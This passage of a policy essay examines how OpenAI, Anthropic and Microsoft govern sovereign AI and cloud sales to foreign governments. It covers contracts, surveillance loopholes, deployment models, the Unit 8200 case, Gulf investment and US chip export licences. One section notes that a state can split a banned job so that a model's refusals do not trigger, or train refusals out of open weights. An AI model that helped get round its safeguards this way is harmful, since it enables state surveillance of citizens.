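These criteria would permit more controversial exceptions than those OpenAI has announced abroad. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU bodies as partners with trusted access to its cyber-defence tools. No Gulf state is on the list. OpenAI goes further in the United States, where it offered agencies custom models for national security, on a limited basis, when it launched its domestic government programme (OpenAI, 2025).

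Anthropic allows itself more discretion. It may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its usage restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The clause does not list any ban that every contract must keep. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions were narrower, letting selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but keeping the bans on disinformation, weapons design, censorship and domestic surveillance.

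OpenAI compares its review process to common law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. The comparison is somewhat generous, because courts publish their judgments, so lawyers on the losing side can point out that a judge treated two similar cases differently. OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits. Outsiders will see any changes to the principles but not necessarily the decisions that led to them. If OpenAI approved a police tool for one monarchy and refused the same tool to another, outsiders might never learn of it.

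### Which rules bind anyone

How strongly a usage rule binds depends on the kind of document it appears in, and a public statement binds least. OpenAI's localisation statement and its July principles are public commitments. Breaking them would embarrass the company, and in some countries a regulator might treat a broken promise as deceptive advertising. But OpenAI can rewrite the text on its own, and a foreign government that wants different terms has signed nothing that forbids them.

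Terms of service are binding, though the supplier usually writes them alone. Anthropic's terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud incorporated its usage policy by reference and allowed the company to update the policy later (Anthropic, 2024). Customers had to make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. The list of banned uses could therefore change within a year of a ministry signing such terms. This helps the supplier respond to new kinds of abuse, but it is difficult for a government that has built its benefits office around the product.

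A large customer can negotiate its own contract instead. The contract might freeze the rules for five years, permit something the standard policy bans, or add restrictions. Microsoft and G42, for example, backed their 2024 partnership with a binding assurance agreement. The negotiated text normally prevails over the standard terms, so someone who has read only the public policy may be wrong about what a particular government is allowed to do.

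The main public accounts of OpenAI's deals abroad summarise the agreements but do not reproduce a signed supply contract. More is known about its Pentagon contract, because an argument broke out over it. OpenAI announced three red lines in that contract: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Critics feared the wording would still let the government spy on Americans, and within days the company added a sentence about domestic surveillance. Emirati residents have not had the same chance to object to the wording of their government's contract.

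The documents governments publicise are often memoranda of understanding, which record shared intentions and usually create no legal duties. Chile's non-binding memorandum with OpenAI, from November 2026, is three pages long. The newspaper El Mercurio obtained the text, and its account appears in Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026). The memorandum's aims are to improve public services, train civil servants, explore support for the science ministry's technology and help start-ups. OpenAI and the ministry will explore the use of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, and products for cybersecurity and health. Their representatives will hold monthly working meetings.

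The memorandum leaves nearly everything else open. It contains no commitment to infrastructure in Chile and leaves matters such as data handling and information security to future contracts. Gael Yeomans, a member of Congress, asked whether OpenAI would get access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the memorandum does not authorise access to state databases, which answers her question only for now. In the same report, the researcher Claudia López warns that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information in a single supplier.

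Agencies may sign those contracts one at a time. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios y abre puerta a servicios* (2026) explains that the first stage is free but public bodies will pay for specific projects later. A health agency that wants its own system would then negotiate the important terms, such as who may see patients' records, perhaps with much less press attention than the minister's signature received. By then, its staff may have used OpenAI's tools for a year. Free trials are a normal way to sell software, and Chile keeps the right to buy from another company, but the agency will have less bargaining power than the ministry had before it signed.

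Other memoranda contain more. In one announced by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, OpenAI commits more than S$300 million to the country's AI sector. Britain's memorandum covers exploring AI in public services and private business, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI and U.K. Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation*. A document's title therefore reveals little about how much its signatories have settled. To find out what officials may do with the model, a citizen needs the later contracts and the usage policy that they incorporate or replace. Even with these documents, a citizen usually cannot sue under a contract between a government and a company.

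### When the law permits the surveillance

Suppose a country makes it a crime to insult the ruler, and a statute lets the interior ministry monitor social media for offenders. The ministry wants a model to read every public post in the country, flag the insulting ones, guess which of their authors support an opposition movement, and send a weekly list to a prosecutor, who decides whom to charge.

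Most people would call this mass surveillance. OpenAI's red line against it has no exemption for lawful monitoring, but the localisation statement does not define mass surveillance. The ministry would reply that it is enforcing the criminal law, as police do everywhere, and that it reads only what people chose to publish.

OpenAI gives a definition in its July principles, but it is of limited help. The company opposes domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", but the statute authorises this monitoring. Whether it is constrained depends on what OpenAI accepts as a constraint, which could be a judge's warrant for each search or a vague duty to respect privacy. OpenAI also opposes retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, but insulting the ruler is illegal there. OpenAI could answer that it means rights under international law, although the text does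 not specify this.

One part of the definition does not depend on local law. OpenAI rules out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people. This clearly covers guessing who supports the opposition and passing the names to a prosecutor. But the ministry could drop the guess, keep the list of insulting posts, and still arrest many of the same people. OpenAI would then have to rely on the word "unconstrained". It could refuse the project under its own principles, but a sales team that wanted the contract could also find an argument for accepting it.

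Critics had already noticed this problem in a different OpenAI text. Gizmodo reported that its ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" might not rule out legal monitoring. The company's current usage policy is clearer because it refers to the authorisation of the individuals themselves, which people on the prosecutor's list have not given. The ministry could still argue that a public post is not private information, or ask for an exception as a law-enforcement customer.

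Anthropic's standard rules would clearly prohibit the project. They ban tracking people's online activity without their consent, and specifically ban monitoring in law-enforcement investigations. They also bar the model from suggesting whom to investigate. The ministry would need a special contract, and Anthropic would consider the ministry's legal authorities, including the same statute, when deciding whether to grant one. Anthropic could still refuse if it judged that no safeguard was adequate.

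The word "mass" is also a problem because a ministry that asks for a daily report on 40 journalists is not watching the whole population, even though the journalists may be in more danger than anyone on the weekly list. OpenAI would have to treat the request as persecution or retaliation, and would need to know who the journalists are and why the ministry chose them. Anthropic's ban on tracking applies regardless of how many people are tracked.

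The sentence that OpenAI added to its Pentagon contract, as Townhall quotes it, bars intentional domestic surveillance of "US persons and nationals", consistent with applicable American laws. It does not protect foreigners abroad, such as a Chilean in Santiago. Every state treats foreigners differently in intelligence work, so this is not peculiar to OpenAI, but a government that buys sovereign AI for protection against foreign powers should notice it. If OpenAI used the same wording in a contract with an autocracy, "applicable laws" would mean the autocrat's laws.

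### Local law or a fixed minimum

The argument for following local law is stronger than an example like this suggests. Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime, and few people think an unelected American company such as OpenAI should ignore the German parliament because American law is more permissive. Estonia decided that pupils' conversations with a chatbot are private correspondence, and the supplier has to respect that too. A government gains little sovereignty from buying a public service if it cannot apply its own law to it. A company that openly disobeyed local law would also put its local staff at risk and probably lose the market.

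OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In the July principles, it writes that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private companies, should decide how governments use AI. But in the same passage it excludes governments that are unaccountable to their people. It is right to do so, because the case for deferring to law depends on the public having some say in that law, through elections, courts or a free press. In a state where the ruler appoints the judges and bans parties, a rule against "unlawful" surveillance lets the ruler decide what the supplier may object to.

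This is why many human-rights lawyers want a fixed minimum. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, hold companies responsible for respecting human rights whether or not national law requires it. A minimum also helps in negotiations, because a supplier that refuses the same request from every customer doesn't have to tell a friendly government that its courts are unreliable. The main objection is that an American company would choose the minimum, possibly under pressure from the American government, and could lower it for a large enough contract.

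A sensible compromise between the two positions would let local law decide the curriculum, the treatment of personal data, and even which content a chatbot leaves out, provided that users are told. The minimum can be a short list of prohibited uses that could put people in prison or in danger, such as identifying the ruler's critics for the police. It should describe those uses directly, because words like "unauthorised" and "lawful" let the host government decide what is allowed.

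By that standard, each supplier has half of what is needed. Anthropic's bans describe specific acts, but its exception for governments has no stated limit. OpenAI rightly pledges not to support prohibited uses "regardless of the partner", but its definition of the most important one depends partly on whether the host has authorised the activity.

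## What the supplier can see and stop

A rule against helping the police track the ruler's critics works only if the supplier can detect violations and stop them. Both depend on where the model runs and who maintains the machines. Suppliers can deliver a model in at least five ways, and those that give a government the most independence also let the supplier see the least.

### Five ways to deliver a model

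In the simplest arrangement, a ministry sends its requests to the supplier's own cloud, often in another country. The supplier can also run the same service from a data centre inside the host country, as OpenAI does for business customers in the UAE, or let a local operator run the cloud with the supplier's technology. In a disconnected deployment, the model runs on computers with no link to the supplier's network. A government can also download an open-weight model and run it without a supplier.

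The table shows the usual position in each case, although a contract can change it.

| Form of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who can read requests | Who can update the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | Supplier | Supplier, if its privacy terms allow | Supplier | Supplier, at once |
| Supplier's cloud in a local data centre | Supplier, on machines in the host country | Supplier, unless technical controls or local law prevent it | Supplier | Supplier remotely; the host by closing the site |
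| Cloud run by a local operator | Operator's machines hold a copy, or pass requests to the supplier | Operator; the supplier only as far as the contract allows | Supplier writes updates, operator installs them | Operator; the supplier by withdrawing software or licences |
| Disconnected deployment | Host's machines hold a copy, which the supplier may have locked | Host | Host, using files from the supplier | Host; the supplier can only refuse updates and renewals |
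| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell versions of the middle three as sovereign clouds. The mildest version, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe it, is an ordinary cloud that the American company owns and runs, with extra software controls. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems. A key is a secret number that makes scrambled data readable again, so a customer who withdraws its key stops Microsoft from reading its stored files.

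Encryption keys protect stored files better than they protect questions sent to a model, because the computer has to decrypt a question for the model to process it. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the text only inside a sealed part of the machine, which the people running the data centre cannot inspect.

In France, local companies run clouds built on American technology. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, uses Google's, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. Both are seeking SecNumCloud, France's highest cloud-security qualification. Their staff control administrative access so that foreign authorities can't simply order the American company to hand over data. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its global network and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries.

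Defence and intelligence agencies are the main buyers of disconnected systems. Amazon has built infrastructure for Britain's intelligence agencies, and the Malaysian company DNeX operates systems based on Google's technology. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these systems are, since many European defence agencies remain closely tied to American suppliers. Even a disconnected system eventually needs security fixes, spare parts and a new licence.

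A government that buys a disconnected cloud does not automatically get a frontier model to run on it. OpenAI's right to approve everyone with access to its models would be difficult to enforce inside a foreign military facility. The company's security paper for partner countries also mentions hardware-backed protection. A supplier could use this to tie an encrypted copy of the weights to particular chips, so that the host could run the model but not copy it. A state with the machine, good engineers and plenty of time might still defeat that protection.

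### One forbidden job in five places

Suppose an intelligence service copies every text message in a country of ten million people. It wants a model to summarise each message and rate how hostile the author is to the government. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard policies both forbid this. If each person sent 20 messages a day, the service would send 200 million requests a day.

On the supplier's own cloud, every message reaches the supplier's computers in readable form. Automatic classifiers can flag suspicious patterns, an employee can investigate, and the company can close the account the same day. OpenAI has caught less careful users this way. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. Another user asked for a proposal for a tool that would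 compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI banned that user but could not establish whether anyone had built the tool.

Those users explained their projects in plain words. An intelligence service that posed as a telephone company and asked only for translations would be harder to catch, because each request would look ordinary. A large bill might still draw the supplier's attention.

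Moving the service to a local data centre changes little at first, since the supplier still runs it. But the host may forbid the supplier from sending records of requests abroad, or require confidential computing. The supplier would then see how much the customer used the model and at what hours, but not the content of the requests. It could still switch the service off if it judged that the usage figures justified doing so.

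If a local company operates the software, the supplier depends on that company to report misuse by its own government. In the Emirates the operator would be G42, whose chairman is the national security adviser, so a report of misuse by the security services might go to the man responsible for them. The supplier could threaten to withdraw its software, but it would first need to hear about the misuse from someone else.

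A disconnected deployment sends the supplier nothing, so the remaining technical safeguard is the model's own training. A model that has learned to refuse mass surveillance will still refuse it offline. That helps if the service asks for a hostility score, but much less if it asks for a summary and has a simpler program do the scoring. With open weights, the service can also train the refusals away without anyone outside knowing.

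### What protects the host also hides misuse

Democratic governments have good reasons to keep an American supplier from seeing too much. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-based companies to provide data they store abroad. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports growing concern about the law even among allies, and cites a November 2025 Canadian government paper that warned of the risk to Canada's data sovereignty. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which is reassuring but implies that such an order could come. When the US government took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported renewed demands for alternatives.

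Customer-held keys, local staff and disconnection are sensible answers to these worries, but they protect a secret police force's list of dissidents as well as they protect a tax office's records. A supplier can give the tax office real privacy and keep a way to inspect the secret police only if it decides in advance which governments get which product.

Some of the monitoring can run inside the host's sealed installation. A misuse classifier could run beside the model and log its alarms, and the supplier might receive only the number of alarms. This works only if the host doesn't tamper with the system and an independent person reads the log. OpenAI lists audit logs and misuse classifiers among the extra safeguards for high-risk government work, although it accepts that in very sensitive settings its own visibility "may appropriately be limited".

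OpenAI kept more control when it sold to the US military. Under that agreement, OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud, decides which safety systems to use, and keeps employees with security clearances involved. A foreign government might accept similar terms, but the employees would probably need that government's clearance, which usually comes with a legal duty of secrecy. They could learn about an abuse and be forbidden to tell headquarters, a problem Microsoft has already faced.

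### Microsoft and the intercepted phone calls

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using. The case mainly concerns cloud storage, with some AI services, rather than a frontier model, but it is the clearest example of a large American supplier enforcing its rules against a foreign government. Microsoft had missed the problem in its own earlier review.

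On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and The Guardian. It found that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

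The project dated from late 2021, when Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit, at times daily, on a customised, separate area of Azure. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Azure let it keep those of a whole population, and its staff aimed for "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it necessarily belonged to the unit.

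Several intelligence sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Three said the unit had used it to prepare air strikes in Gaza, and one officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. The Israeli army said it acted under international law, and later denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

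Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company told the reporters that it had not known about any such use, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. Headquarters may not have known. A source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the files were, but that it was easy to guess when a customer had run out of space for audio files.

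Microsoft had already investigated once, and reported on 15 May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. The company also pointed out that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. Those limits don't explain what it missed, because the recordings were on Microsoft's own servers.

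After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers read Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, contracts and emails, but none of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

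That admission means that enforcing Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance depended on someone outside the company discovering violations. The second review also shows that a supplier can learn a good deal without reading anyone's files, because invoices and engineers' emails were enough to support the decision. Microsoft had most of those records in May but did not yet know what to look for.

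### What Microsoft cut off, and what continued

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions belonging to one unit, covering some cloud storage and AI services. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel also continued.

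The unit probably lost little data. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. It says the unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. According to intelligence sources, the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper.

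The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, called Microsoft's decision a positive step against surveillance. By May 2026 EFF was complaining that Microsoft had not disclosed its full findings or listed the services it had suspended, and it joined Amnesty International and three other groups in a letter asking the company to publish this information. The June summary ran to a few pages and did not list the suspended services. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) also criticises the inquiry because nobody examined the stored data, so it could not establish what the unit had kept there or how the unit had used it in operations.

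Microsoft's defence on that point is reasonable. If the company opened a ministry's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation, no government would trust it, and the next accusation might concern a hospital or a court. But Microsoft could have asked the ministry to let an inspector they both accepted examine the files. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate, but has not published the reply.

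In May 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, and several managers had left after investigators from headquarters looked into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. The investigators had reportedly also examined other military units, and whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the report and temporarily put the subsidiary under its French management.

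Microsoft then announced five changes. It will review national-security contracts more carefully before signing, reconsider its policies when circumstances change, give staff clearer guidance, let them report concerns anonymously, and re-examine how it manages employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). None of the changes lets the company see more of what customers do. Microsoft is relying on employees to notice and report abuses. This makes sensible use of what employees already know, but may be of little help in countries where reporting abuses is a crime.

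Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, concluded from the September decision that private companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches", including to limit a state's surveillance. The effect on Israeli surveillance is less clear. Microsoft withdrew a service that made a vast archive convenient, but the unit had somewhere else to move the archive. One source had said that Azure cost significantly more than buying servers would have.

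### Contracts that forbid switching off

Israel had prepared for such a decision years earlier. In 2022, its justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. The finance ministry had similar worries when it drew up Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021. Both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, which would keep government data away from foreign regulators.

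The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, reports that the contract also bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to a ministry analysis, the government may use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Microsoft reportedly lost the tender partly because its rivals accepted these conditions.

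The documents also describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company would pay Israel a sum based on the telephone code of the court's country. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for an American order and 3,900 for an Italian one. Several former American prosecutors doubted that this was legal. Google said any suggestion that it evaded its legal duties was false, Amazon denied having processes to get round confidentiality orders, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the claim that it forces companies to break the law.

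Google and Amazon control the computers, so they can switch the service off, but doing so could be very expensive. They may also not know when to do it. Amazon told the reporters that it has no "visibility" into its customers' workloads, and Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies* cites an internal Google report showing that Google could not monitor how Israel used its cloud either. If the archive did move to Amazon, its new supplier has fewer ways to act than Microsoft had.

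A buyer of sovereign AI could ask for the same clause. A democracy that fears a foreign company's politics would find it attractive, and a supplier competing for a multibillion-dollar contract might agree. But a supplier that signs it has in practice given up its usage policy. Governments should be able to get notice, an appeal and time to move their data before a suspension, but they don't need a promise that misuse will never lead to one.

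### Since Microsoft's decision

The public record since September 2025 contains no clear case of an American AI supplier cutting off a foreign government customer for misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI banned apparent Chinese officials, but they were using ordinary accounts, not access provided under a government contract.

In an earlier case, Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools unlock phones, stopped supplying Serbian customers in 2025 after Amnesty International documented abuses. teiss' *Cellebrite cuts Serbia off over alleged phone cracking abuses* reports that experts found traces of a Cellebrite product and of Serbian spyware on the phone of Slaviša Milanov, an investigative journalist whom police had detained. In both this case and Microsoft's, outsiders found the evidence and had either a leaked document or a phone to examine, but misuse of a language model may leave them with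 neither.

In the closest later case, the government cut off the supplier. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on US military use of its models, one on fully autonomous weapons and the other on mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department set a deadline, and President Trump banned the government from using Anthropic. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission". The government objected to the supplier having any veto. A foreign ministry that depends on one supplier may object too, though few could replace it as quickly as Washington could.

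### Money from the host

A supplier also has to want to look for misuse, and the revenue from a large customer gives it a reason not to. Microsoft estimated in internal documents from 2023 that Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Employees pushed the other way by disrupting company events, as did 60 investors whose shares were worth $80 million, a tiny part of Microsoft. The investors' complaint was hard to ignore more because of the publicity than because of the size of their holdings.

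Gulf states are investors as well as customers. Albergotti reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, in a secondary sale that valued the company at $500 billion. The sellers were existing shareholders, so OpenAI received none of the money. Several buyers bought about $6.6 billion of shares in total, so MGX acquired at most about 1 per cent of the company in the sale. MGX was also a founding investor in the American Stargate project.

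A stake of that size would not let Abu Dhabi block the closure of a ministry's account, but the hope of further investment could have more influence on OpenAI's decision. In February 2026, OpenAI was discussing the special ChatGPT with G42 while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise a further $50 billion. Albergotti thought Emirati capital might be crucial. If a safety employee had found evidence of misuse in Abu Dhabi at that time, the managers deciding what to do would have known about both negotiations. No public evidence shows that investment has influenced OpenAI's enforcement, but an outsider would be unlikely to see such influence.

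In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it, but argued that the Gulf had so much capital that staying at the frontier without it would be very hard. He wanted purely financial investors with no say in the company. He warned, however, that the prospect of more investment in later rounds could give them soft power, making their other requests harder to refuse.

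Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September, and MGX invested in the company in February 2026. Amodei's distinction between money and control is real, since a shareholder without a board seat can't read customers' requests or change a usage policy. But his warning about later rounds applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, as long as either needs to raise such large sums.

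A supplier may also invest in the local operator. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Smith, who later announced the decision on Israel, joined its board. The board seat may help Microsoft see what G42 is doing, but the investment gives Microsoft a financial interest in the success of a company whose customers it may one day have to cut off. It would help if suppliers kept enforcement staff separate from sales and fundraising, and published how many government accounts they have restricted, even without naming them.

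### OpenAI's offer to democratic overseers

OpenAI has proposed that public institutions do more of the checking. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, published on 18 August 2026, it promises "democratic government oversight bodies" $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products over the next year. These bodies could include a parliamentary intelligence committee or an inspector general. OpenAI will also work with them on pilot tools for examining AI-assisted government decisions.

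If an agency used a model to help decide whom to investigate, a reviewer with one of these tools could look at what officials asked, what the model answered and which other software it used. The overseers, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials would see them. OpenAI wants the tools to work with other companies' models where feasible, which matters because an agency may use several.

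Inspection by a national committee is a promising answer to the conflict between privacy and monitoring. A German committee could inspect a disconnected system in Germany without any request leaving the country or an American company reading it. The committee would also have a legal right to ask questions, which OpenAI does not have. But its tools could only show what the agency has recorded, so the law or the contract has to require complete logs from the start.

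OpenAI names no foreign partner in the announcement, but it doesn't limit the offer to the United States, so an Australian or Estonian oversight body could presumably apply. The sum is small for a worldwide programme and a tiny fraction of what OpenAI has promised Singapore alone, but two well-staffed pilots might still teach other overseers a lot.

The offer would do much less for people in the Emirates, where the Federal National Council is advisory and there is probably no body that is both independent of the rulers and allowed to inspect the security services. In its July principles, OpenAI commits not to deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. Read literally, that commitment rules out selling powerful AI to any security service that answers only to the ruler.

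## What US licences require of Gulf data centres

The large Gulf data centres run on American-designed chips, and since 2023, sending the most advanced ones to the region has generally required a US export licence. The US government can therefore refuse chips to a whole country, which is a broader power than OpenAI's ability to refuse its models to a ministry. Officials can also attach conditions to a licence. They could require the buyer to keep Chinese companies or the secret police off the machines. The published terms contain a good deal about China but almost nothing about the people living under the governments concerned.

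### The projects in late 2026

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which is planned to have 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended its unveiling on 15 May 2025. G42 is building the campus and will operate it with American companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's official announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest clouds, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

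The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In September 2026 its first 200 megawatts were still due to come online that year, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The rule about American and approved clouds limits who may sell computing services from the campus, but Emirati ministries can still buy from those sellers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency in the country to the world's most advanced models. Officials are also considering specially protected sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, so they apparently expect the armed forces to be users too.

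The protected sites are part of a redesign that began after Iran attacked the Gulf states in the 2026 war. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the UAE to spread the rest of the campus across the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

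Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. The fund now owns 51 per cent and the oil company Saudi Aramco 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The $667m in loans will pay for chips, substations and grid connections.

Sources differ on Humain's targets. Arab News gives 3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, gives 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. The two 2030 figures may measure different things, since a data centre also needs power for cooling. Both are far above the 467 megawatts of total capacity that all data centres in Saudi Arabia had in early 2026.

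Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm among Humain's partners, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and a plan to make xAI's chatbot, Grok, available nationwide.

Much of this capacity is for foreign customers. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The first customer for its planned campus at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, is the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). Renting computers to foreigners is a sensible business for a country with cheap energy, but it isn't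 strictly sovereign AI.

| Project | Who leads or owns it | Planned capacity | Progress | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | G42 leads, with American partners | 5 GW | Redesign under way in September 2026 | US hyperscalers, approved cloud companies and their customers |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus | G42 leads, with OpenAI, Oracle and others | 1 GW | First 200 MW due in 2026 | The same, with Emirati agencies and businesses among the expected customers |
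| Humain's data centres | Public Investment Fund 51%, Aramco 49% | 1.9 or 3 GW by 2030 | 467 MW in all Saudi data centres in early 2026 | xAI, Nebius, an unnamed US company and Saudi users |

### From application to penalty

Suppose an American company wants to sell Humain 10,000 advanced chips. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. The application names the buyer, the site, the final users and the purpose. BIS normally consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. An executive order sets 90 days for the whole process.

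Politically sensitive cases take much longer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker Microsoft's deal with G42. Both companies grew frustrated as they waited for the licences.

An approved licence specifies the number of chips and the parties involved, and usually adds conditions. The government has not published the conditions for the Gulf, but some of its general rules show what it tends to ask for. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed certain chips to be sold to China in limited cases. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, sellers must certify, among other things, that there is enough supply left for American buyers, that the chips are independently tested in the United States, and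 that customers and remote users are checked. For an earlier programme of trusted data centres, BIS asked for security in ownership, data, supply chains and staffing.

After delivery, the licence may require the buyer or seller to report where the chips are and who uses them. BIS can also send an officer to inspect them, and it posts some officers abroad for this purpose, including in Dubai. An inspector in a foreign data centre needs the host's cooperation. Counting 10,000 chips in their racks is manageable, but finding out what they were used for last month is much harder, and the licence may not require anyone to report it.

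Software could do some of the chip counting. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, recommends easier export terms for chips that can prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within tens or hundreds of miles of the server. A chip moved from Riyadh to Shenzhen would fail the test or stop replying, which would raise suspicion. Because the test checks only location, a chip in Riyadh would pass even if it were used to rate the loyalty of Saudi citizens.

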